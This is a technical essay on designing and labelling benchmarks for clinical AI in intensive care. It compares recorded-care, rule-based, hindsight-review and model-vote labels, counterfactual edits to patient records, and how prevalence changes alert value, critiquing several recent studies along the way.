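| A published rule applied to the record | The model applies the rule to the facts | A value is missing or misread, or the rule does not suit the patient |
| Expert review | The model agrees with these experts | Experts disagree, or they know things that nobody knew at the time |
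| A vote of models, checked by clinicians | The model agrees with other models | The voting models share a misreading that no clinician sees |

### Recorded actions and later events

The easiest label to get is whatever the staff did. If the doctors gave fluid, then "give fluid" is correct, and a high score means that the model behaves like these doctors, who sometimes make mistakes. For *RealICU* (Shen, Shen and colleagues, 2026), senior intensive care physicians reviewed 2,196 recorded actions from MIMIC-IV and could see the rest of each stay. They rated 72% of the actions as best practice, 22% as acceptable and 5% as potentially harmful. Of the 930 half-hour windows they reviewed, 93 contained at least one potentially harmful action, so a model that copied the staff perfectly would have given potentially harmful advice in one window in ten. The team mostly chose windows when staff were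 busy, so the share over whole stays may be lower.

Copying the staff's decisions can also mislead when the staff acted well. If a dying patient's family and doctors agree to stop treatment, staff turn off the vasopressor even though blood pressure is low. That may be right for this patient, but if the agreement appears only in a note that the model never sees, the benchmark treats stopping the drug as the correct response to low blood pressure. Treatment policies trained on records can learn the same mistake, as the next section describes.

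Recorded care is easy to turn into questions automatically. Xie, Han and colleagues (2026) produced 960,067 questions for *EHRBench* from MIMIC-III, MIMIC-IV and a private database at Emory Healthcare. Some ask for a diagnosis missing from a patient's list, some for a treatment, and some for a diagnosis at the patient's next hospital stay.

1. A medical language model reads a stay and proposes linked pairs, such as high blood sugar and insulin.
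2. A program looks up each pair in SemMedDB, a database of statements that software extracted from the abstracts of medical papers. It keeps the pair only if the database supports the link and does not contradict it. This left 62,786 of 465,748 pairs, or 13.5%.
3. The language model suggests wrong options, and others come from the records of other patients. The program deletes any option that the database links to the patient's listed conditions.
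4. Each remaining pair becomes up to 16 questions, with different wording and numbers of options.

The best of 31 models, GPT-5.2, answered 70.9% of questions correctly. Across all models, average accuracy was 69% on treatments, 55% on missing diagnoses and 47% on the next stay. Xie and colleagues argue that the benchmark is reliable because stronger models did better and accuracy fell from 62% with four options to 52% with six. This is weak evidence that the labels are correct, since both patterns would appear even if a fair share of the labels were wrong. An option is marked wrong only because the database has no statement linking it to the patient's conditions, but a drug without such a statement might still help. The 960,067 questions also come from only 62,786 pairs, so they are far from independent.

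Using the patient's later outcome as the correct answer avoids judging the staff's decisions, and an outcome such as death is hard to dispute. However, treatment can change the outcome. Suppose 100 patients would all deteriorate without treatment, and staff rescue 50 of them. A model that flagged all 100 would be scored as wrong on half of them, even though every one was in danger. A model that flagged only the 50 whom staff failed to rescue would get a perfect score. This distortion is greatest for the conditions that a hospital treats best.

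### Labels calculated from a rule

In the invented lactate example, a rule makes urgent review the correct answer if mean arterial pressure is below 65 mmHg or lactate is at least 4 mmol/L. The patient has a pressure of 72 and a lactate of 4.6, so the correct answer is to ask for review. Both numbers are among the eight facts the model sees, so the answer is fixed at hour 24 and doesn't depend on what happens to the patient afterwards.

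The table shows how three very simple programs would score on the 100 cases in each stratum.

| Program | Neither sign | Low pressure only | High lactate only | Both signs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the rule | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| Always asks for review | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 75% |
| Looks only at blood pressure | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 75% |

The program that looks only at blood pressure has the fault the benchmark is meant to find, but its overall accuracy matches that of a program that ignores the patient altogether, so only their scores on each stratum distinguish them.

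A program that applies the rule gets every answer right without predicting anything. A perfect score from a language model would likewise show only that it can compare two numbers with two thresholds. That is worth testing, because some models may fail. But every patient with high lactate and normal blood pressure has the same label, so the benchmark can't measure how well a model predicts which of them will be worse by the next morning. If the question states the rule, the benchmark tests whether the model follows it. Otherwise, it tests whether the model uses the same thresholds as the builder, and a model that recommends review at a lactate of 3.5 loses points even though its caution is defensible.

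To test prediction in the invented example, the builder adds a second label that records whether the patient died or started a vasopressor between hours 24 and 48. If the patient's lactate falls overnight and neither event happens, the rule's label is yes and the outcome label is no. Both labels are correct, because the first concerns what staff should do at hour 24 and the second concerns what happened next. Starting a vasopressor is a doctor's decision, so the builder should also report deaths separately.

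Staniek, Sokolov and Riezler (2025), in *Guideline-Based Medical Reasoning in LLMs*, measured both rule-following and prediction on MIMIC-III patients. Their code calculated SOFA scores for the first and second 24 hours of the stay. It labelled a patient as having sepsis if the second score was at least two points higher and staff had begun antibiotics and blood cultures on the first day. The models received data from only the first 24 hours. The team trained a small language model (8 billion parameters) on 15,000 calculations written out step by step. They compared it with models without this training, some much larger, that received the rule and one worked example.

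| What the trained model had to do | Correct |
|---|---|
| Draw the sepsis conclusion that followed from its own earlier steps | 100% |
| Calculate the SOFA score for the day it saw | 97.9% |
| Calculate the SOFA score for the next day | 20.3% |

On the first of these tasks, the untrained models were right 74% to 97% of the time. A model can pass this check with the wrong patient values, because the check tests only whether each step follows from the one before.

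Predicting sepsis was much harder. Only 7.3% of patients had the label, so accuracy is not very informative. The trained model's F1 score was 0.254, and a version connected to a separate forecasting model reached 0.309. Boosted decision trees trained directly on the same 24 hours scored between 0.300 and 0.332. This suggests the main limit was how well the first day's data could predict the second day, rather than the language models' grasp of the rule.

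Labels calculated this way can be reproduced from the data, but they can still be wrong. If nobody suspected a patient's infection, the record has no antibiotics or cultures and the label is "no sepsis", so the label partly reflects what doctors noticed. Staniek and colleagues also tested exceptions to the SOFA rules for patients with certain chronic diseases or treatments. They identified some of these patients by diagnosis codes, which is acceptable for testing whether a model can learn an exception but would be leakage in a test of prediction.

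### Physicians who know how the stay ended

Expert reviewers can judge what the staff did, and they can see more of the stay than the model does. In the *RealICU* benchmark, physicians saw the whole stay, while the models saw only what staff had recorded up to the moment of the test.

Shen and colleagues chose 94 patients, balancing survivors against patients who died, and stays of more than 96 hours against shorter ones. They divided each stay into 30-minute windows because 80% of staff actions came within 30 minutes of the previous one. For each window, the benchmark has four tasks:

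- **Patient status:** say whether the patient is improving, stable or deteriorating.
- **Acute problems:** list the problems that need active management.
- **Recommended actions:** list actions likely to help within the next hour.
- **Red flags:** avoid actions that could harm this particular patient. The model does not list these. A program checks whether any of its recommendations match the physicians' list.

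At least two of five senior physicians independently labelled about ten windows per stay. Agreement between them was 0.985 on status, 0.980 on problems, 0.826 on actions and 0.916 on red flags. The team removed the labels on which the physicians disagreed, 1% of the status labels and 13% of the red flags. It then used Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was also given the whole stay, to label 11,862 windows. Gemini's F1 scores against the physicians' labels were at least 0.895 on all four tasks.

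The tested models did far worse. The table compares models given everything recorded so far with models using ICU-Evo, the team's own system, which keeps organised notes on the patient during the stay. A problem counts as found if at least one of the model's five suggestions matches the physicians' list.

| Model | Status correct, full history | Status correct, ICU-Evo | Problem found, full history | Problem found, ICU-Evo |
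|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29.8% | 45.9% | 48.6% | 82.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.4% | 31.2% | 51.0% | 86.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 22.5% | 25.3% | 38.4% | 60.0% |

Newer models have since replaced all three. The physicians labelled 63% of the windows as stable, so a program that always answered "stable" would have been more accurate on status than any of these systems. Shen and colleagues also report an F1 score averaged over the three answers, which gives the rarer ones equal weight. By my calculation from the published shares, always answering "stable" would score about 0.26, and the best system scored 0.365.

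The results on harmful advice are less reliable. In the main table, 47% of GPT-5.4's recommendations with ICU-Evo matched a red flag, as did 30% of Gemini's. The breakdown by disease contradicts these figures. GPT-5.4's rate was between 10% and 18% in the five disease groups that make up 82% of the patients. Even if every recommendation for the other patients had matched a red flag, its overall rate would be only about 30%. A rate of 10% to 15% fits the breakdown better for both models.

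The strongest argument for hindsight labels is that they can correct bad decisions, as hospitals do when they review the quality of past care. One *RealICU* patient had bleeding around the brain and dangerously high pressure inside the skull. ICU-Evo recommended concentrated salt or sugar solutions, a usual treatment. The physicians had marked routine doses as dangerous because the patient's sodium was already 155 mEq/L, well above normal. This label is fair because the model could have identified the danger from facts available at the time.

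Other labels may depend on information that nobody had at the time. Gemini's F1 score on patient status was 0.987 when it was given records from the whole stay, but 0.365 when it was given only past records. Shen and colleagues conclude that the models have enough medical knowledge but are poor at combining evidence over time. However, some of the gap must come from seeing later records, since deterioration is much easier to recognise after seeing the next two days. Testing physicians who see only past records would show how much of the gap this explains.

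Knowing the outcome can also bias a reviewer's judgement of earlier events. In Gemini's labels, patients who later died already looked worse at admission than those who survived. Shen and colleagues take this as a sign that the labels are coherent, and the patients who died may well have been sicker from the start. But the same pattern would appear if knowing about the deaths had influenced the labels. They did warn Gemini that a patient who later dies can still be stable at a given moment.

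A benchmark builder could have physicians label each case twice, first using only the records available at the time of the decision and then using the records of the whole stay. When the two labels agree, a model that gives a different answer can fairly be marked wrong. Cases where the labels differ should be scored separately, because hindsight changed the physicians' answer.

Answers set by hindsight review still partly reward imitating the recorded care. The recommended actions in *RealICU* are the recorded actions that physicians rated as best practice or acceptable, plus any they thought were missing. In one window, the only recorded actions were a drink of water and a weighing. Those became the correct recommendations, so ICU-Evo's suggestions to reduce a diuretic and check potassium counted as misses.

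### When clinicians disagree

Researchers often measure agreement with kappa (κ), which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two raters each call 63% of windows stable, 22% deteriorating and 15% improving. They would agree on about 47% by chance, so if they agree on 80%, κ is about 0.62.

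Agreement can be low even among specialists. Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making*, used labels from 11 intensive care consultants at one Glasgow hospital. Each consultant had rated the severity of the same 60 cases on a five-point scale, using six facts such as heart rate and drug doses. Agreement among the consultants, measured by kappa (κ), was 0.383. The team trained a separate model on each consultant's labels and ran all 11 on Swiss patients, where the average κ between pairs of models was 0.255. They found no single expert whose labels were clearly best. Models built from a simple majority vote were worse than those built from a vote limited to consultants whose labels a model could learn consistently.

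*RealICU*'s physicians agreed much more, perhaps partly because they saw the whole stay instead of six numbers. In a controlled benchmark with a short feature set, experts who see only those features may have to guess.

Many benchmark builders drop the cases on which experts disagree, which makes the test easier. In Nagoor, Hederman and colleagues (2026), *Clinical sentiment analysis of ICU notes*, five clinicians read 300 notes and judged whether the writer thought the patient was improving, deteriorating or neither, or had given no indication. Their agreement was low (kappa 0.186). The team tested models only on the 110 notes where at least four clinicians agreed, including 32 where all five did. On doctors' notes, the models averaged 82% accuracy where all five agreed and 76% where at least four did. They would probably have done worse on the other 190 notes.

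It is better to keep the disputed cases, report them separately and compare the model with a second clinician. If two clinicians agree on 80% of cases, a model that agrees with one of them 80% of the time does about as well as the other.

### Votes of models, and what clinicians check

Full expert review is expensive, so benchmarks that use it are usually small. For *PhysicianBench* (2026), a panel of 11 physicians reviewed all 100 tasks over several rounds. Larger benchmarks rely on reviewing a sample. For *ObGynLongBench* (2026), three resident physicians checked 100 of 1,500 questions, and the team estimated that fewer than 5% of all the answers were clearly wrong. However, the residents could see the proposed answers, and accepting an answer is easier than reaching it independently.

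A vote among models can label far more cases, as in CliniCARE-Bench, where three models voted and clinicians checked a sample. Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, used voting to audit MedCalc-Bench, which asks models to calculate medical scores from descriptions of patients. GPT-4 had extracted the facts for the original labels, and scripts had calculated the scores. Ye and colleagues had five copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro recalculate each of the 1,047 test answers, and generally accepted a new label when at least four agreed. At least 27% of the original labels were probably wrong or impossible to calculate. For example, one script had counted part of the Glasgow Coma Scale twice.

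Physicians then worked out the answers to 50 of the most disputed cases, mostly without seeing either label. Their answers matched the new labels in 37 cases and the original labels in 10. The original labels' 80% error rate in this sample overstates their overall error rate, because the team picked these cases for their disagreement. Still, the errors were common enough that leading models scored 16 to 23 percentage points lower against the original labels than against the corrected ones.

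Copies of one model can misread a case in the same way, and a vote among them won't reveal the error. Using models from different companies helps with this. The physicians also saw only cases where the new and old labels differed, so they could not catch mistakes common to both. Sending clinicians a random sample of the cases where the labels agreed helps catch these.

### When "cannot be decided" is the correct answer

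Some questions have no answer in the record. The copies of Gemini gave the same answer on 887 of the MedCalc-Bench test cases, and for 66 of these the answer was that the score could not be calculated. One case called for a sodium correction meant for patients with high blood sugar, but the patient's blood sugar was low. The original label was a number, so a model that correctly declined to answer would have been marked wrong.

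"Cannot be decided" should be the correct answer when the benchmark's builder can name the missing fact that would settle the question, or when the rule does not apply to the patient. Disagreement among clinicians is not enough to justify this answer, because one of them may have overlooked something or the instructions may have been vague. This answer also makes little sense when somebody has to act. A nurse must either call a doctor or not, so a risk estimate expresses doubt better in that case.

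A builder who lets models decline to answer should count unsupported definite answers and needless refusals separately, as CliniCARE-Bench does, because two models with the same accuracy may make opposite errors.

In the invented lactate example, every patient has both a blood pressure and a recent lactate, so the rule always gives an answer. If the builder also included patients without a lactate result, a pressure of 60 would still be enough to ask for urgent review, whatever the lactate was. For a patient with a pressure of 72, the correct answer would be that the rule cannot be applied until someone measures the lactate.

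## Changing one fact at a time in a real case

To make a counterfactual edit, the builder copies a real case, changes one fact and holds the others fixed. The model is then tested on both versions. The builder needs to know only whether the change should raise the patient's risk of death, lower it or leave it the same, not the true risk itself. This takes less information than a reference label, which gives the right answer for the whole case and often requires expert review or knowledge of what happened later.

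Pias and colleagues varied the three parts of the Glasgow Coma Scale (eye opening, speech and movement) in the records of healthy survivors. With eye opening and speech normal, a channel-wise neural network estimated the risk of death at 58% when the movement score was 3 out of 6, and at 1% when it was 1, the lowest possible score. The true risks are unknown, but a patient who is worse in one respect and otherwise the same should not get a much lower estimate.

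### What an edit measures

If two versions of a case differ in one input, and the model always gives the same output for the same input, any change in the answer is an effect of that input. Prevalence doesn't affect this comparison. Adding a thousand healthy patients to the benchmark would change the positive predictive value, but not the model's answers to these two versions.

Lowering the lactate in a record shows how the model uses that entry, not how a change in lactate would affect the patient. If staff lowered the patient's actual lactate by restoring the circulation, heart rate and blood pressure would probably change too.

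Language models can answer the same question differently on each run. The builder can switch off random sampling or run the unedited case several times to see how much the answer varies by itself.

For each case, let *d* be the model's estimate for the edited version minus its estimate for the original. Builders usually summarise *d* in one of these ways:

- The average change is the mean of *d* over all the edited cases. It measures how strongly the model responds.
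- The share in the expected direction is the percentage of cases in which *d* has the sign that clinical knowledge predicts. It ignores size, so a model that moves every estimate by a tenth of a point can score 100%.
- Invariance applies to edits that should not matter. It is the average size of *d* with the sign removed, or the share of cases in which *d* is zero. With the signs left in, a rise of ten points in one case and a fall of ten in another would average to zero.

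*Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) uses an invariance test, which adds one phrase to the description of an emergency patient, such as a note that the patient needs an interpreter or has no insurance. The symptoms, vital signs and examination findings stay the same, so the model's answer should not change. But the original description has no such phrase, so a changed answer could be a reaction to any extra text. Adding a neutral phrase of similar length to the original would show whether the model reacts to what the phrase says or only to the added text.

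In the invented lactate example, the builder takes a patient with a lactate of 5 mmol/L and a normal blood pressure, lowers the lactate to 1.5 and holds the other seven features fixed. The risk estimate should fall. The rule's label also changes, because neither sign now calls for urgent review. If the patient had low blood pressure, the label would stay the same. The outcome label can't carry over to the edited version, because the record shows only what happened when the patient's lactate was 5.

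### A complete build: edits to breathing

Zeng and Zhang built their benchmark from MIMIC-IV to test how a language model revises its estimate as a patient's condition changes.

1. From 65,366 intensive care stays, they found 2,025 adults who first went on invasive ventilation between 12 and 72 hours after admission, and 24,998 eligible controls who did not.
2. They set snapshots at 6, 12, 18 and 24 hours and kept only those before ventilation began. Two ventilated patients had fewer than two such snapshots and dropped out.
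3. They matched 1,000 ventilated patients to 1,000 controls of the same sex, in the same type of unit and within ten years of age. The average age difference was 0.02 years. Controls also had to stay long enough to cover the same snapshots and the following 24 hours, a rule that uses the future.
4. For each of the resulting 6,580 snapshots, they gave the model recent vital signs and blood results and asked for the chance of invasive ventilation within 24 hours. The correct answer was no for a patient whose ventilation began later than that.
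5. They then edited the new evidence at 4,545 of the 4,580 snapshots that followed a patient's first. The other 35 lacked a breathing rate or an oxygen saturation to start from.

The patient's previous measurements and the model's previous assessment stayed the same in every edited snapshot. The new evidence had six versions, three worse than before and three better. In each, breathing rate, oxygen saturation (the share of the blood's oxygen carriers that are full) and the flow of extra oxygen changed together.

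| Size of edit | Breathing rate, per minute | Oxygen saturation, points | Oxygen flow, litres per minute | Average change in risk if worse, points | Average change in risk if better, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtle | 4 | 2 | 1 | +16.4 | −11.7 |
| Moderate | 8 | 4 | 2 | +30.9 | −18.7 |
| Strong | 14 | 7 | 4 | +45.2 | −25.6 |

Estimates moved in the expected direction in at least 97% of the worsening versions and 87% of the improving ones. Two control versions added text but no new measurements. The estimate stayed the same in 97% of cases when the text only repeated the previous measurements, and it never changed when the text stated that no new measurements were available. The model was therefore responding to the measurements, not merely to extra text.

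Despite these sensible responses, the model's AUROC on the unedited snapshots was only about 0.54. It had learned that faster breathing and less oxygen are bad signs, but ranking real patients requires weighing many facts that differ at once. The edits also cannot show whether a rise of 45 points is the right size, because nobody knows how often such a patient would need a ventilator. They test only the direction and order of the responses.

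Worsening evidence moved the estimates more than improving evidence, partly because an estimate of 20% can rise by 80 points but fall by only 20. Zeng and Zhang therefore divided each change by the largest change possible in that direction. On this scale, the difference reversed slightly for subtle edits (−0.03) but remained for moderate (0.06) and strong ones (0.16). They conclude that the model may be slow to lower its estimate when a patient recovers.

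Another explanation is that the improving edits were smaller in practice. A patient who breathes 16 times a minute, with a saturation of 98% and no extra oxygen, has little room to improve. Saturation cannot rise above 100%, oxygen flow cannot fall below zero, and two breaths a minute would be an emergency. Because the edits had to stay within physiological limits, a "strong improvement" for this patient would be a small change, while a "strong worsening" could be full size. Dividing by how far the estimate could still move does not correct for this. A fairer comparison would use only patients whose readings could move equally far in both directions.

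A second experiment held the patient's measurements fixed and changed only the previous risk estimate supplied to the model, from 10% to 90%. The model's new estimate rose by 26 percentage points on average, and by 24 points in a separately built group of 2,000 patients where the outcome was the start of a vasopressor. Moving towards an earlier estimate can be reasonable if that estimate draws on evidence no longer included in the model's data. Here it did not, because the team made up the figure and the model's data covered the previous 24 hours, which at these snapshots was the whole stay in intensive care. The model could not detect that the figure was made up, so the result mostly measures how easily a wrong estimate early in a stay would spread to later ones.

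The edits give clearer evidence of this than the unedited cases do. In the unedited cases, supplying the model's real previous estimate worsened more of the later estimates than it improved, but it also raised them by 9.5 points on average. At least half of these snapshots came from patients who never went on a ventilator, and for them raising the estimate adds error. The balance of harm and benefit therefore depends on the mix of patients, whereas the 26-point shift from the edits comes from comparing answers about the same patient.

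Simple fixes did little. Warning the model that its earlier assessment might be wrong reduced that assessment's influence but increased the average error. A stricter rule kept the influence only when several breathing measurements had moved in the same direction as the estimate. Among the changes that affected accuracy, this rule reduced the share that were harmful from 60% to 47%. However, only 5.6% of the estimates met the rule, and the average error was no lower than if the model had ignored its earlier assessment.

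Zeng and Zhang tested the edited cases on only one small open-weight model, Qwen3-8B. They tested seven other models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, only on the unedited cases. The previous assessment increased the average error of all seven. The strongest current models are much more capable and may respond differently to both kinds of edit.

### Edits to test treatment policies

Edits are especially useful for treatment policies, which are hard to check against recorded outcomes. In *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, Ren and Liao (2026) tested two policies that recommend doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors for MIMIC-III patients with sepsis. MedDT learned to copy clinicians' doses and receives the doses already given as an input. HCT-RL, the team's own design, does not receive past doses. Its training gives more weight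 to unusual decisions and discourages doses unlike those in the records.

MedDT did much better on the usual measure, the mean squared error between a model's doses and the clinicians', scoring 0.0098 against 0.0742 for HCT-RL. The team then replaced every patient's lactate with each of 15 levels, from two standard deviations below the average to five above, and left everything else unchanged. As lactate rose, HCT-RL's average treatment increased steadily, by about 10%. MedDT's fell by about 15% and partly recovered only at the highest levels. The rank correlation between lactate and treatment, which is 1 if treatment always rises with lactate, was +1.00 for HCT-RL and −0.67 for MedDT.

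Ren and Liao attribute this to the withdrawal of care from dying patients, who often have very high lactate. A policy that copies the records can learn that high lactate calls for less treatment. They call this "toxic mimicry". The explanation is plausible, but the study did not test it directly because its data did not label patients who had moved to comfort care. A direct test would be to identify these patients from their notes, remove them, retrain MedDT and see whether the fall disappeared.

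The lactate result needs caution. The team trained each policy five times from different random starting points but reported the lactate test only for the run with the lowest validation error, and did not repeat it on MIMIC-IV. A rank correlation of +1.00 depends only on the order of the values, so it doesn't show how large the change was, and a 10% increase over seven standard deviations of lactate is a weak response. "Treatment" here combines fluid and vasopressor doses, so the fall in MedDT's treatment could come from either, and high lactate is not always a reason to give more fluid. The lowest lactate levels may also be impossible, since two standard deviations below average would be −1.5 mmol/L in a group with an average of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 2.

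Another test added random noise to creatinine, which Ren and Liao treat as irrelevant to the two doses. HCT-RL's recommendations changed by 0.032 on average over the five runs, compared with 0.060 for MedDT's. But kidney failure can result from poor circulation and is a reason to give fluid cautiously, so a doctor might well take creatinine into account. A policy that ignored every input would also get a perfect score on this test.

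The blood pressure test is more convincing because the expected direction is clearer. The team lowered blood pressure in ten steps, first alone and then while raising heart rate and lactate. HCT-RL increased the vasopressor dose faster when all three worsened, while MedDT's doses hardly differed between the two situations. On MIMIC-IV, MedDT's dose was lower when all three worsened than when only blood pressure did. MIMIC-IV is only a partly independent check, because it comes from the same hospital as MIMIC-III and the two databases overlap in time.

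HCT-RL performed best on every test, but its developers also designed the tests. It differs from MedDT in several ways, and the study did not remove these differences one at a time, so the results do not show which of them helped. The results are still good evidence that a policy can copy clinicians closely yet respond to lactate in a way no clinician would defend.

### Edits to notes, and edits towards recovery

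The effect of an edit can depend on how much other information the model is given. In *DeVisE*, Zurdo Tagliabue, Oss Boll and colleagues (2025) made 166,731 edits to the admission notes of 1,001 MIMIC-IV patients. Each edit changed only a vital sign or the patient's age, gender or ethnicity. Eight language models predicted whether the patient would die and how long the stay would last, once from the full note and once from a short list of only the vital signs and demographics.

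The team sorted vital signs into five levels, from very low to very high, and expected that moving a vital sign away from normal would raise the risk of death and lengthen the stay. The table gives averages over the eight models. An answer flips when the edit changes the model's final choice.

| Prediction and format | Moved in the expected direction | Answer flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Death, full note | 67.1% | 4.4% |
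| Death, short list | 87.9% | 21.9% |
| Length of stay, full note | 65.2% | 3.4% |
| Length of stay, short list | 81.0% | 29.0% |

The models responded more sensibly to the short list, probably because each vital sign was a larger part of the evidence. A full note may also contradict the edit. If the builder changes the heart rate to 120 but the examination section still says "regular rate and rhythm", a model that uses both can reasonably change its output less. So a small response to an edited note could mean that the model gives vital signs too little weight or that it took the contradiction into account.

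GPT-OSS-120B had the highest accuracy for predicting death from the short list, 93%, but 93% of the patients survived, and the model's other scores match those of a program that always predicts survival. Its estimates still moved in the expected direction in 82% of edits, which shows that the model was using the vital signs even though its final answer almost never changed.

The expected direction is a kind of label, and it can be wrong. *DeVisE* counts a systolic blood pressure (the peak pressure of each heartbeat) of 90 to 119 mmHg as normal and 120 to 139 as high. The average in these patients was 129, so lowering a typical patient's pressure to 110 counts as an improvement, which few intensive care doctors would accept as a general rule. Very low and very high values count as equally severe, so a change from 65 to 145 counts as no change in severity, though it would be a major improvement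 for most patients. The team acknowledges this limitation. Longer stays are also a doubtful sign of worse illness, because the sickest patients may die early.

Qu and Färber (2026), in *Vital Trace*, edited only towards recovery, which makes the expected direction easier to defend. Their system splits the work of predicting risk among four copies of a language model. The copies share 21 handwritten rules and a running score of the patient's condition. At each step of 1,000 stays from MIMIC-IV and 1,000 from eICU, four kinds of edit apply where the readings call for them:

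- If mean arterial pressure is below 65 mmHg, it becomes 75.
- If lactate is rising, its trend becomes "stable" and its value becomes no higher than 2.0 mmol/L.
- If creatinine is high or rising, it falls and its trend becomes "stable".
- If oxygen saturation is below 92%, it becomes 95%, and if the breathing rate is above 24, it becomes 20.

The lactate edit has to change the trend as well as the value, because a low lactate labelled "rising" would describe a different patient from the intended one. With Llama 3.3 70B as the language model, the system's risk estimate fell as expected in 85.2% of checks on MIMIC-IV and 83.2% on eICU. For the same model alone, without the rules or the running score, the figures were 71.3% and 70.2%. Across seven language models, the system's lowest figure was 78.6%.

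Some of this gain comes from the system's design. The handwritten rules raise the risk when mean arterial pressure is below 65 or lactate is rising, and the edits remove the conditions that trigger them. This is legitimate in a clinical tool, but it is weak evidence that the language model understands recovery better. Consistency also did not guarantee good predictions. On eICU, the most consistent version, built on ClinicalCamel-70B, scored 84.4% on the edits but had an AUROC of 0.544, hardly better than chance.

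### Patients who could not exist

The main objection to edited cases is that they may describe impossible patients. The example patient in *DeVisE* has a blood pressure of 118/51 mmHg. The second number is the diastolic pressure, the lowest pressure between heartbeats, and its "very high" range is 90 to 140. Changing only this number can therefore produce a reading of 118/130, in which the lowest pressure is above the highest. Any change in a model's answer would still be caused by the edit, but it would matter little because no real patient could have this reading.

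Some cases are merely rare. Pias and colleagues' patient who speaks normally but does not move, even in response to pain, could have a high spinal injury. A model might see few such patients in training, so its 1% estimate could reflect a failure on an unusual combination rather than a general error in how it handles the coma scale.

Small edits are less likely to produce an impossible patient, and edits towards normal are usually safer than edits away from it. In the invented lactate example, lowering lactate from 5 to 1.5 is a large change, but patients with normal blood pressure and normal lactate are common on any ward. Raising a well patient's lactate to 5 would be harder to defend. An edit can also be too small, because a model has no good reason to respond to a change within the error of a laboratory test.

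A joint edit changes several related measurements at once. Zeng and Zhang, for example, changed breathing rate, saturation and oxygen flow together. This makes the patient more believable, but the builder no longer knows which measurement caused the model's response. Ren and Liao edited blood pressure both alone and together with related measurements, which shows how much the other measurements add but not which of them matters more.

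Clinicians can also check the edited cases. For *MedEinst* (2026), a benchmark of 5,383 pairs of cases in which edited findings change the correct diagnosis, four physicians reviewed a sample of 1,500 pairs against seven criteria, including whether both cases were plausible, the edits minimal and the diagnoses appropriate. The paper reports that 96.1% of the pairs met all seven, but only 94.3% met one particular criterion, so the overall figure should be no higher than 94.3%. Most pairs still seem acceptable, but they are narratives of symptoms, not hourly intensive care data.

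*Improving Rare Medication Recommendation with Counterfactual Data Augmentation and Large Language Models* (2026) used a more demanding design, in which a licensed expert and several language models judged 50 original and 50 edited records in the same way. They could not consistently tell the two kinds apart. Including original records shows how often reviewers find fault with real records. However, with one expert and 50 edited records, the test can rule out only frequent errors. The records also list diagnoses, procedures and drugs, and an impossible combination of these is harder to spot than a diastolic pressure above the systolic.

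A builder can also avoid invented patients altogether by searching the database for two real patients who have nearly the same age, blood pressure and other features, but different lactates. Because both patients are real, their combinations of values are certainly possible. If the model sees only the eight features, no other differences between the patients can affect its answers. However, close matches on the other seven features are scarce, and any small differences that remain will account for some of the change in the model's answer.

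Editing a case doesn't show how much a model's prediction should change, but data from real patients can help estimate this. Among the Brazilian patients with sepsis whose blood pressure did not stay low, the 28-day death rate was 16 percentage points higher in those with high lactate than in those without. This gap is a rough guide to how much high lactate should change a prediction of 28-day mortality. It is probably too large for the lactate example, which holds the other features fixed, because patients with high lactate also tend to have faster heart rates and worse kidney function. Comparing closely matched patients would give a better estimate. Against that estimate, an average change of 2 points would look too small, and one of 45 too large.

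### The average depends on which cases the builder edits

The average change in a model's estimate depends on which patients are in the benchmark, although the change in any one case does not. This is true even of the simplest models. Suppose that a logistic regression multiplies the odds of death by 0.35 when lactate falls from 5 to 1.5. The estimate falls by 24 points, to 26%, for a patient at 50% risk, but only by about 3 points, to 1.8%, for a patient at 5%. The model applies the same multiplier to both patients, but it would appear to respond strongly to lactate in a benchmark of severely ill patients and barely at all in a benchmark of healthier ones.

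Zeng and Zhang found an average difference of 0.16 between strong worsening and strong improving edits, after adjusting for the room available for change. Across four groups ordered from the lowest to the highest previous risk estimate by the model, the differences were 0.324, 0.046, 0.036 and 0.067. The average is far above three of these figures, so the lowest-risk group must have supplied at least a third of the cases. With few such patients, the experiment would have found only a slight average difference.

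In tests by Pias and colleagues, models missed 66% of injuries. Nearly all of the 177,507 test cases are edited copies of records from only five healthy survivors. The edits cover many vital-sign values but only five patient backgrounds, and the figure might have been higher or lower if the tests had started from patients who were already moderately ill.

An average can also hide the fault the builder is looking for. Suppose that a model in the invented lactate example uses lactate only when blood pressure is low. Lowering lactate to 1.5 reduces its estimate by 20 points in patients with both signs and does not change it in patients with high lactate alone. With 100 patients from each stratum, the average change is −10 points, which looks reasonable. On a ward where four in five patients with high lactate have normal blood pressure, it would be −4. The builder should therefore report the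 change for each stratum, because the zero for high lactate alone reveals the fault.

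## From benchmark scores to rates in a real hospital

When a benchmark builder draws equal numbers of cases from each stratum, the overall score describes a mix of patients that no hospital has. The builder can convert some scores into a ward's rates with simple arithmetic if they know enough about how the ward's patients differ from the benchmark's. For other differences the arithmetic fails, and the builder needs to test the model on a natural cohort.

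### Prevalence and the value of an alert

Positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct, depends on sensitivity, specificity and prevalence. Prevalence is the share of patients who have the condition or outcome. Among all patients, the share who receive a correct alert is prevalence × sensitivity, and the share who receive a false one is (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity). So

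positive predictive value = (prevalence × sensitivity) / [prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)].

The table applies this to a model with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity.

| Prevalence | Correct alerts per 10,000 patients | False alerts per 10,000 patients | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,000 | 500 | 89% |
| 7.5% | 600 | 925 | 39% |
| 2% | 160 | 980 | 14% |

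The first row is a benchmark in which half the patients have the outcome, like Zeng and Zhang's matched ventilation cohort. The second uses the prevalence among stays eligible before matching, where 2,025 of 27,023 patients went on a ventilator. A nurse who trusted the benchmark figure would expect one in nine alerts to be false, but three in five would be.

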